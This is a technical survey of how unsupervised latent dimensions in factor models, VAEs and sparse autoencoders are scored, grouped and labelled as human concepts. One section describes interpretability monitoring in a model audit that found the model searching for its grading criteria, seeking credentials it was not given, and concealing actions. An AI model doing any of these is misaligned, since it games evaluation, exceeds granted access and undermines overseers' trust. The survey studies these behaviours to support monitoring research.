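# Matching unsupervised latent dimensions to named human concepts: scoring, grouping and labelling after training

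## Latent dimensions, human concepts and the step between them

Many statistical and machine-learning models describe data through internal variables that nobody specified beforehand. A model trained on photographs of birds may reduce each picture to a few thousand numbers, one of which may rise whenever the bird has a striped belly. Nothing in the model connects that number with the words "striped belly". Somebody has to check afterwards which pictures raise the number, compare it with its neighbours and name it. Psychologists have worked this way with questionnaires since the early twentieth century, and researchers now do much the same with neural networks for vision and language, on a far larger scale.

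A *latent dimension*, or latent, is one learned coordinate of a model's internal representation; papers on neural networks often call it a "feature". A *concept* is a category that people recognise and can name, such as "striped" or "Texas". In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) similarly defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and adds that the relevant concepts depend on the task. A *label* is the wording attached to a latent, or to a group of latents, after training. The *analyst* is the person or language model that chooses the group or writes the label.

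### Why training leaves latents unnamed

Suppose several hundred students rate fifty statements, such as "I find it easy to concentrate on tasks", from one to five. Some answers rise and fall together. Factor analysis accounts for these correlations with a much smaller number of unobserved variables, the factors. In the form that Tuazon, Olea and Juayong (2026), in *FactorFlow*, give (with Λ here for the loadings), the model is

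$$X = \mu + \Lambda F + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ holds the $M$ observed answers, $\mu$ their means, $F$ the $T$ factors and $\varepsilon$ the errors. $\Lambda$ is an $M \times T$ table of loadings, and each loading is the covariance between one statement and one factor. To name a factor, the analyst reads the statements that load most heavily on it. If they all concern worry, the factor becomes "anxiety". The fitted model holds only the loadings, and the word comes from somebody reading the questions.

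The data do not determine which factors there are to name. For any rotation matrix $R$, $(\Lambda R)(R^{\top}F) = \Lambda F$, so infinitely many rotated sets of loadings and factors fit exactly as well as the originals. Researchers try several rotations and keep the one that makes most sense to them, so human judgement about what is meaningful enters before anyone writes a label. Sometimes no rotation gives a clear interpretation. For *Author Name Co-Mention Analysis* (2013), two social scientists labelled factors made of groups of authors. They easily labelled one "Theory of Society", but left question marks on "Biographies?" and "Psychology?" because they had reached no clear agreement after an hour's discussion. The most doubtful factor turned out to be an artefact of a dataset that did not separate authors with the same name.

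Labelling a latent dimension does not affect how well the model fits the data, so the fit cannot be used to detect a bad label. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts factors from language models' scores on many tasks and has a language model propose skill names for them. Changing any of those names would not change any factor, loading or score.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that encodes each input as a small set of variables and reconstructs the input from them. Researchers often hope that each variable will capture one independent way the inputs differ. Schwalbe points out that these variables need not match human concepts, especially when training is unsupervised. Human concepts are often correlated. For example, people distinguish "bearded" from "male", but the two tend to occur together in photographs of faces, so a method that looks for independent factors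 may merge them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a model that already exists, that is, on the lists of numbers the model computes on the way from input to output. Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites their joint activity as a sum of a few active latents from a large dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write the encoder and decoder as

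$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} z + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of $D$ numbers that the original model produced for one input, and $b$ is a learned offset of the same length. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one column for each of the $L$ latents, and multiplying by it gives each latent a raw score. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, for instance by keeping only the positive ones or only the $K$ largest. The result is $z$, the list of latent activations. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one row per latent, and each row is a direction in the original model's activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these rows, each weighted by its latent's activation, plus $b$.

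Training minimises $\mathcal{R}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(x)$, where $\mathcal{R}$ measures the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{S}$ encourages sparsity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Designs that keep only the $K$ largest scores enforce sparsity directly. Sparsity removes the rotational freedom of factor analysis, since rotating $z$ would generally make its zero entries nonzero. When training ends, the analyst has $L$ directions with index numbers but no names.

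In concept bottleneck models, by contrast, units are assigned their concepts before training. Developers list the concepts, collect examples annotated with each one, and train a particular unit to signal each concept, such as "striped belly". This requires annotation and limits the concepts to a closed vocabulary. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that a fixed set of concepts may miss new representations the model has learned. Unsupervised training can find such representations, but somebody then has to name them, and the names may again come from a closed vocabulary. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) names its learned directions by checking how well each one picks out regions that people have annotated in images. This procedure, which the paper presents as a best effort, can only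 assign names that the annotators used.

### Four decisions after training

To get from numbered latents to a named concept, the analyst must decide how to score the latents against the concept, which ones will represent it, how to combine them into one unit if there are several, and how to label the result.

In the bird-image example, people have marked every striped belly in a set of photographs. The analyst compares each latent's activity with these marks and finds that no single latent matches them well. Of the two that come closest, one is active on stripes anywhere on the bird and the other on the belly whatever its pattern. The analyst chooses these two as representatives and needs a rule for combining them. If the combined unit counts as active whenever either latent is, it will also pick out striped wings and plain bellies. Requiring both latents to be active comes nearer to the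 concept, though a bird with striped wings and a visible plain belly could still activate the unit. The analyst chooses a rule and labels the combined unit "striped belly".

Klotz and colleagues use this split between stripes and belly to illustrate why one concept may need several latents. Someone who sees only the label "striped belly" can't tell that it combines two latents, or what rule joins them.

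Methods differ in the order of their steps and in how strict each step is. For each latent, *SPARC* (2025) takes the fifty samples that activate it most and names the latent after the most common concept category among them if that category's share exceeds 0.3. Sixteen samples are therefore enough for a name, and the other 34 could show something else. Latents below the threshold stay unlabelled. *SPARC* then pools latents that share a name. *ConceptScope* (2025) is stricter before naming. It first discards latents that never become strongly active on a large image collection, along with others that seem uninformative or tangled. A language model then names the remaining 3,103 latents, about a tenth of the original dictionary. The final list of concepts describes only that tenth and leaves out many of the latents that would have been hardest to name.

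### What a label can claim

A label on a latent dimension could stand for any of three claims, each needing different evidence, but people read it as a plain fact about the model.

The weakest claim is one of association, that the latent is active when the concept is present. A score against annotated pictures supports this directly. In the terms of *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, such a latent carries information about the concept, but it also carries information about many other things. The review gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell's activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, and on this reading all three descriptions are correct. An association score can therefore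 rank candidate labels, but it cannot show that only one fits.

The response claim is that the latent responds to the concept itself and not to something that tends to occur with it. If most of the striped-bellied birds in the photographs were sitting among reeds, a latent for reeds would score well on "striped belly". An analyst can test for this by changing only the belly and checking whether the latent changes. Klotz and colleagues built image pairs of this kind with an image-editing model. For one SAE design trained on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but beyond a fairly small size the matched latents responded less and less reliably to the edits. A better association score can therefore come with weaker evidence for the response claim.

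The use claim is the stronger claim that the model itself uses the latent as that concept, so that later computation depends on it in the way the label suggests. Baker and colleagues note that a system may hold relevant information in an easily readable form and never use it. With an SAE, the analyst must also show that the direction corresponding to $z$ affects the model's computation, because the SAE computes $z$ and the original model normally does not.

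Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets stricter conditions for such a claim. A pattern of activity should bear information about a property, the system should use that information for its task, and the pattern should be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition makes a label useful for explaining mistakes. Harding imagines a language model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside the model represents part of speech and can do so wrongly. Likewise, if the bird model mistakes a shadow for stripes and names the wrong species, "the striped-belly latent was active" explains the error only if the latent represents striped bellies and the answer depended on it.

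### The number of latents and the weight on their labels

Testing all three claims by hand is realistic only for a handful of latents. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that typical SAEs have 16,384 to 262,144 latents and that manual inspection usually covers around a hundred. At a minute per latent, inspecting the largest of these SAEs would take more than two years of full-time work, and a minute is hardly enough to check even an association. These figures are for a single SAE, which normally covers one layer. The experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used a 16,384-latent SAE after each of a model's 26 layers, or 425,984 latents in all, and the model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries of up to a million. For comparison, Tuazon and colleagues already consider the 350 loadings of a model with seven factors and fifty questions a lot to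 keep track of. Researchers therefore let language models write most of the labels and grade them too. Kim and colleagues worry that this is circular, since there is no true label to compare either step with.

People have begun to rely on these labels. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a pre-release safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had picked out SAE latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a loophole), and they flagged training transcripts where one of these latents peaked unusually high. A "strategic manipulation" latent, for example, led them to an episode in which the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on. But latents also activated when the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, and the researchers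 removed those groups of transcripts. The latents were correctly associated with the concept in these cases, but the audit needed evidence about the model's own conduct. Filtering can remove such false alarms, but it can't recover a transcript that was never flagged because the label was on the wrong latent.

The same report describes a latent whose label seems right but is misleading. The latent, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active when the model searched for credentials it had not been given while trying to finish a task. When Anthropic amplified the latent strongly, the model searched much less, often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. The label alone would suggest the opposite effect. Turning the latent down also reduced the searching, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the latent as carrying disapproval of the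 action along with the idea of it, which is plausible but could not have been inferred from the label.

Fixing the names in advance does not remove the difficulty. Anthropic also monitored directions for emotions, which it had derived from stories about characters who feel them. Activation along the "desperation" direction rose while the model kept failing at a task and fell once it found a solution, even a dishonest one. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that two readings fit such results. The model may have something that functions like desperation and drives its behavior, or the direction may pick up part of a richer representation of the situation, an agent running out of options, which human writers describe in emotional language. Peiris prefers the second reading, partly because defenders of the first can always bring in another emotion when a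 result does not fit. The same objection applies to the second reading, since its defenders can always describe another situation.

The choice matters for monitoring because a monitor that watches for desperation has a good chance of catching the behaviour early if the emotional label names what drives it. If the label names only a correlate, the monitor may miss a model calmly concealing what it has done. Anthropic's report examines two such episodes using SAE latents but not emotion readings, and Peiris proposes applying both methods to the same transcripts. Flat emotion readings alongside strongly active concealment latents would be strong evidence against relying on the emotional labels.

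## Why a concept seldom matches exactly one latent dimension

### Rotation in factor analysis

An analyst can rotate the factors of the questionnaire model described earlier without changing its fit, and the reason lies in the covariances of the answers. Assume, as is usual, that the factors have variance one and correlate neither with each other nor with the errors. The covariances of the observed answers are then

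$$\Sigma = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

where $\Psi$ holds the error variances. The factors themselves have dropped out, so the data constrain the loadings only through the product $\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$. Now take any orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning one for which $RR^{\top} = I$ (rotations are the familiar case), and replace $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda R$:

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{\top} = \Lambda R R^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

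Rotating the factors leaves every covariance the same. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because it remains even if the analyst knows the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ exactly. Assuming normally distributed factors would not help either, because they are still normal after rotation (Shalizi, 2016, *Factor Models*).

Suppose an analyst fits two factors to four school tests and finds the loadings in the "verbal" and "mathematical" columns below. A turn of 45 degrees, with one sign flipped for readability, gives two new factors:

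$$G = \frac{V + M}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{V - M}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Test | Verbal ($V$) | Mathematical ($M$) | General ability ($G$) | Verbal minus mathematical ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Geometry | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.28 |

The loadings are rotated by the same rule as the factors, so vocabulary's loadings become $(0.8 + 0.2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and $(0.8 - 0.2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$. The covariance between vocabulary and algebra is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ in the original solution and $0.50 - 0.18 = 0.32$ in the rotated one. The other covariances are also unchanged.

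One analyst would report that students have a verbal and a mathematical ability, while another would describe the same fit as a general ability $G$ and a leaning $D$ towards words or numbers. In the rotated solution, verbal ability is $(G + D)/\sqrt{2}$, so a concept that matched one dimension now needs two. Rotating the factors by 20 degrees instead gives an equally good fit, but neither factor has an obvious name. Shalizi questions how such factors can be interpreted.

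Stronger assumptions can determine the axes. Independent component analysis can recover the underlying variables if they are independent, combine linearly and do not follow normal distributions. This guarantee generally fails for neural networks because they are not linear.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version of the problem. A representation is *disentangled* if a change in one underlying factor changes only one of its variables. Let $z$ be a list of $d > 1$ independent factors that generate the data, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The theorem says that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the range of $z$ onto itself, for which

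$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ (almost everywhere)}, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u$$

The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable depends on every old one, while the condition on the probabilities ensures that the new variables have exactly the same joint distribution as the old ones.

The proof uses a rotation. Each factor first goes through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between zero and one, and then through the inverse of the standard normal one, which makes it standard normal. Multiplying the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries mixes all the factors but leaves the components independent and standard normal. Undoing the earlier steps then restores the original distributions.

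One process might generate pictures of a square by varying its size and brightness independently. By the theorem, a second process whose two variables each mix size with brightness can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A VAE trains only on the pictures, which contain no evidence for one process over the other. If its variables separate size from brightness, they are entangled relative to the second process. People's preference for "size" and "brightness" therefore comes from something other than the pictures.

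The theorem assumes independent factors (Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones), a learner that has only samples of the data, and no restriction on how the data are generated. The last assumption is the weakest when the theorem is applied in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) grants that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally learn the factors people want. But those models need a bias that happens to suit the data, and the analyst can't use the data alone to check whether they have one.

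Extra information can help distinguish between representations that fit the data equally well. Annotations do this directly. Weaker forms include knowing that certain examples share a factor, letting a learner act on its surroundings and observe what changes, and using the order of frames in a video. Locatello and colleagues consider temporal structure especially interesting because there are positive results on using it to recover nonlinear components.

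They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven image datasets with fifty random seeds per setting. A random seed fixes the arbitrary starting values of a training run. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. When settings tuned on one dataset were used on another, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model on the same score in only about 59% of trials. Finding the good runs therefore required labels, which unsupervised training is meant to avoid.

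### What a match would require

Even a disentangled variable can be hard to name. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define *alignment* as the condition under which a person can safely transfer a name from a concept to a machine variable. Let $G$ be the factors behind the data, some of which people understand, and let $M_j$ be a machine variable that ought to be interpretable. Alignment requires that each such variable have the form

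$$M_j = \mu_j\left(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\right)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one understandable factor, $\mu_j$ is a function and $N_j$ is independent noise. Every understandable factor must have at least one variable. There are two further conditions:

- With $G_{\pi(j)}$ held fixed, $M_j$ must not change when someone forcibly changes any other factor.
- As $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ must always rise or always fall.

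Marconato and colleagues prove that requiring a variable to be unaffected by other factors is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment also requires the variable to rise or fall steadily with its own factor. A variable that depends only on an object's size, but is high for small objects, low for medium ones and high again for large ones, is disentangled but not aligned. Anyone who labelled it "size" would misread it. Marconato and colleagues picture a person turning a knob for each factor and watching the machine's variables. The person should be able to tell which variable moves and what its movement means.

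For a yes-or-no concept, a dimension meets the requirement of a steady rise or fall if its average value differs between examples with and without the concept. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the other condition, that the dimension carry no information about other concepts. Annotation does not guarantee this either. A network can learn "shape" and "size" from fully annotated pictures, yet a classifier can still infer the object's rough position from those two variables because information about position has leaked into them.

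The definition allows several variables to be copies of one factor, since a person can trace them all back to it, but it excludes variables that each represent only part of a concept. For example, a variable that is active only on striped wings changes when the stripes move to the belly, even though the bird is still striped.

There is also a geometric obstacle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set $C$ of points in activation space, one for each example. In an SAE that simply keeps positive scores, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A single latent can therefore pick out exactly $C$ only if

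$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(X \setminus C)} = \varnothing$$

where $X$ is the set of all examples, $\text{Conv}$ adds every point lying between members of a set, and the bar adds the set's boundary. Put simply, a flat wall must fit between the concept and everything else. If other examples surround the concept on all sides, no single wall will do, though several latents can fence it in if the analyst requires them all to be active. Some concepts defeat even that. If sparrows lie in the middle of the region for birds, no such combination can isolate "birds other than sparrows", because the region has a hole in it. These results say which matches *could* exist for freely chosen latents. Training may not find them.

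### How sparsity splits, absorbs and merges concepts

Sparsity stops an SAE's latents from rotating freely, but it favours latents that can reconstruct the activations with the least latent activity, and these need not match the concepts people would name.

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents divide up one concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a case from 2023 in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text within base64, and none of them matched base64 as a whole. A larger dictionary can give each variety its own direction, so one active latent can represent what would otherwise take the general latent plus a correction.

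In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, relay an example from earlier work, in which a latent for words starting with L appears alongside a latent for the token "lion". The general latent may then not activate on "lion". Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, explain this with an idealised case. Let $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{sp}}$ be perpendicular directions for the general and the specific feature, and suppose that wherever the specific feature is present, the general one is $c$ times as strong. A single latent can then represent both if it points along $d_{\text{sp}} + c\, d_{\text{gen}}$. The reconstruction is unchanged, and one latent is active instead of two. The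 latent for "lion" still encodes that the word starts with L, but an analyst who relies on the general latent will miss this and may wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter.

A single latent can merge concepts that people keep apart. Leask and colleagues imagine data with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe the data with two active at a time, while nine latents, one per combination, need only one active at a time. A penalty on total activity also favours merging. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, the penalty for a blue square is $1 + 1 = 2$ with separate latents and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with a merged one. A large enough dictionary is therefore likely to contain a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue", even though colour and shape vary independently in the data.

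To look for merging in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE for the language model GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for "rugby" included sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents are therefore informative, but they explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The Einstein latent may well contain information that its meta-latents miss, and these results don't show that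 meta-latents are any closer to the units the model uses.

### Latents that change with size, seed and context

If larger dictionaries only divided up the latents of smaller ones, an analyst could treat dictionary size as a zoom setting. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. When a transferred latent improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. When it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated something already there. Similarity between decoder directions predicted fairly well which would happen, and they used a cosine of 0.7 as the dividing line. (The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

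By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Other latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as expected if concepts merge. Changing the dictionary size therefore adds, divides and combines concepts at once. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is correct and advise choosing one to suit the task. This is reasonable, but it means the analyst partly chooses which concepts are available before labelling starts.

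Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed and changed only the random seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they trained the Pythia SAE with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight runs.

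The unshared latents had worse descriptions on average, but some were intelligible. One latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. An analyst with only the second SAE would not have seen that concept or had any reason to suspect it was missing.

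How stable the latents are depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose used a design that keeps a fixed number of the largest scores. Designs that penalise total activity were more stable, and earlier studies of smaller ones on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Longer training also increased the shared fraction, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The 30% figure is therefore not fixed, but the move to larger dictionaries tends to lower it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) notes a similar problem in vision models, where small changes in sparsity, size or initialisation lead to very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error.

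Even within one trained SAE, the latents that accompany a concept vary with its context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents were active on a noun in a sentence such as "This is a shovel", then put up to five adjectives in front of the noun. Between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents typically switched off, and more did so as adjectives were added. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one would expect the original latents to stay active and some new ones to join them. Sufficiently wide SAEs did behave this way on artificial data built from known features.

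Absorption may explain some of the loss, since "yellow shovel" might have a latent of its own, but Bolik and colleagues found much the same pattern in SAEs designed to reduce absorption and judge this explanation incomplete. Their measure may overstate some of the loss because it counts a latent only as on or off, so a weak activation that falls below the threshold counts as much as a strong one that disappears. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had also been active at an earlier layer, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. Even so, if an analyst assembles a group of latents for "shovel" from the bare noun, a good part of the group may be inactive the next time a shovel is mentioned.

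### Three senses of "the same latent"

All these comparisons need a rule for when two latents count as the same. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three. Write $h_j(x)$ for the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$ and $d_j$ for its decoder direction, scaled to length one. *Decoder similarity* asks whether two latents point the same way:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle$$

*Activation similarity* asks whether they are active on the same inputs. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over inputs, and let $w_j$ be the energy of latent $j$, which is the average of its squared activation. Then

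$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \mathbb{E}[h_j h_k] \,\big/ \sqrt{w_j w_k}$$

*Causal similarity* asks whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. If $F$ is the rest of the model's computation and $a(x)$ the activation that the SAE reconstructs, removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

The causal score has the same form as the activation score, with these changes in output in place of the activations.

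Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs perfectly. Suppose the model's activation always lies along one direction $g$ and varies only in strength. One latent is active for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2, both with decoder direction $g$. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose the activation always contains two perpendicular directions in equal strength, with one latent for each. The two latents are active on the same inputs, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

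Neither similar activations nor similar decoder directions reliably indicate that two latents have similar causal effects. When the rest of the computation is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after that computation has transformed them. Latents with nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if later layers respond only to the small difference between those directions. Analysts often match latents across SAEs by comparing decoder directions, but a close match does not show that the first latent's label fits the second latent's activations or effects.

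Splitting lowers activation similarity in a way that is easy to misread. Suppose one SAE has a latent with activation $h_j$, and another divides it among several latents, each of which copies $h_j$ on its own share of the inputs and is zero elsewhere. Let $m$ be the original latent's energy and $m_i$ the energy that falls to part $i$. The product $h_j h_{k_i}$ is nonzero only on that part's inputs, so its average is $m_i$, and

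$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j, k_i) = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m \, m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

For an even split in four, each part's similarity to the original is $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, although the four together reproduce it exactly. Someone searching for a single counterpart with a threshold of 0.7 would report that the latent had disappeared. A high score can also hide a whole class of exceptions, because a general latent that has lost a fifth of its energy to absorption still has a similarity of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ to its intact version.

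Suvorikova and colleagues measure how much the latents of two SAEs correspond, instead of giving each pair a yes-or-no match. Their method divides each latent's energy among the latents of the other SAE so that the total penalty is lowest, with higher penalties for dissimilar pairs. In a very small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, nearly 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only about 55% of what the second received. The first is nearly contained in the second, though someone reading the top tokens would probably have given both the same name. These shares depend on the texts used, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they do not show that two latents have the same meaning or effect.

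### If single neurons mostly have one job

Much of this trouble comes from dictionaries that researchers train on top of a model because they believe its own neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two publications challenge that belief. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. It estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

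If this holds across models, it removes three problems. A neuron is part of the network, so it does not depend on the size or seed of a dictionary trained afterwards. Neurons also can't be rotated freely, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating them would change what it computes. Finally, the analyst would no longer have to show that an SAE's direction corresponds to something in the model.

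Even if each neuron has one main function, a concept may still correspond to many neurons. Fifty neurons might each detect some variety of legal language, and the analyst would still have to decide which of them make up "legal language" and how to combine them. A neuron may also have minor functions, which could matter when someone uses it to monitor a model. The estimate covers a single model and leaves about a tenth of its neurons unaccounted for.

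Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata for the view that neurons which seem to mix concepts often detect a single coherent pattern. In their framework, the set of inputs that activates a neuron is already a concept, and the neuron looks mixed only relative to human vocabulary. For example, a neuron that is active on both tigers and cars may be detecting a specific pattern that no ordinary word covers. Labelling it "tigers and cars" would describe its activity correctly without identifying that pattern.

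## Scoring dimensions and choosing representatives

A concept may be spread over several latents in a dictionary that also contains tens of thousands of unrelated ones. To find the relevant latents, the analyst scores every latent and keeps the highest-scoring ones as *representative dimensions* of the concept. An *association score* measures how closely a latent's activity follows the presence of the concept in annotated data. An *attribution score* estimates how much a latent contributes to a chosen model output, such as the probability of the word "Texas". The highest-scoring latents often differ between the two kinds of score.

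### Association scores

To compute an F1 score, the analyst first turns each activation into a yes or a no and compares it with the annotation. Let TP be the number of examples where the latent is active and the concept present, FP the number where only the latent is active, and FN the number where only the concept is present. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

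In their one-to-one matching, Klotz and colleagues give each annotated attribute the latent with the highest F1.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. A broad latent is active on 80 of these and on 120 other photographs, so its F1 is about 0.53. A narrow latent is active on only 40 of the striped bellies and on nothing else. Its F1 is higher, about 0.57, although it misses more than half the cases. If the collection had half as many photographs without striped bellies, the broad latent would be active on about 60 of them instead of 120, and its F1 would be higher than the narrow latent's, at 0.67. The ranking therefore depends on how common the concept is in the collection, which is unrelated to the model.

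Mutual information measures how much knowing the latent's activation $a$ reduces uncertainty about the concept $c$:

$$I(a; c) = \sum_{a,\,c} p(a, c)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a, c)}{p(a)\, p(c)}$$

In the original collection, mutual information is nearly equal for the two latents, at 0.145 bits for the narrow one and 0.140 for the broad one. Mutual information can also detect relationships that do not rise or fall steadily, but it ignores direction. A latent that is inactive exactly when the belly is striped scores as high as one that is active exactly then, even though the first latent's F1 is zero.

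Both scores measure each latent separately. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) scores all the latents together. It trains a regression model to predict each concept from all the latents, and measures how much each latent contributes to the prediction. These contributions form an *importance matrix* $M$, with a row for each of the $L$ latents and a column for each of the $K$ concepts. If the model is a lasso, a linear regression that pushes most weights to zero, $M_{ij}$ is the size of the weight on latent $i$ when predicting concept $j$. If it is a random forest, a collection of decision trees, $M_{ij}$ is the share of the trees' splits that use latent $i$.

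Two scores summarise the matrix. Let $p_{ij}$ be $M_{ij}$ divided by the total of its row, and $q_{ij}$ be $M_{ij}$ divided by the total of its column. Then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} q_{ij} \log_L q_{ij}$$

$D_i$, the disentanglement of latent $i$, is 1 if the latent matters for predicting only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. $C_j$, the completeness of concept $j$, is 1 if only one latent contributes to predicting the concept and 0 if all latents contribute equally. A concept with low completeness has no obvious single latent to represent it.

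Eastwood and Williams tried this on computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. The scores depended a good deal on the regression model. Switching from the lasso to random forests raised one type of VAE's disentanglement score from 0.66 to 0.90 and reduced another model's lead over it from 0.09 to 0.01. Every model they tested used several variables to represent the teapot's horizontal angle. A single variable doesn't represent an angle well because angles wrap around, and some of the variables resembled the angle's sine and cosine.

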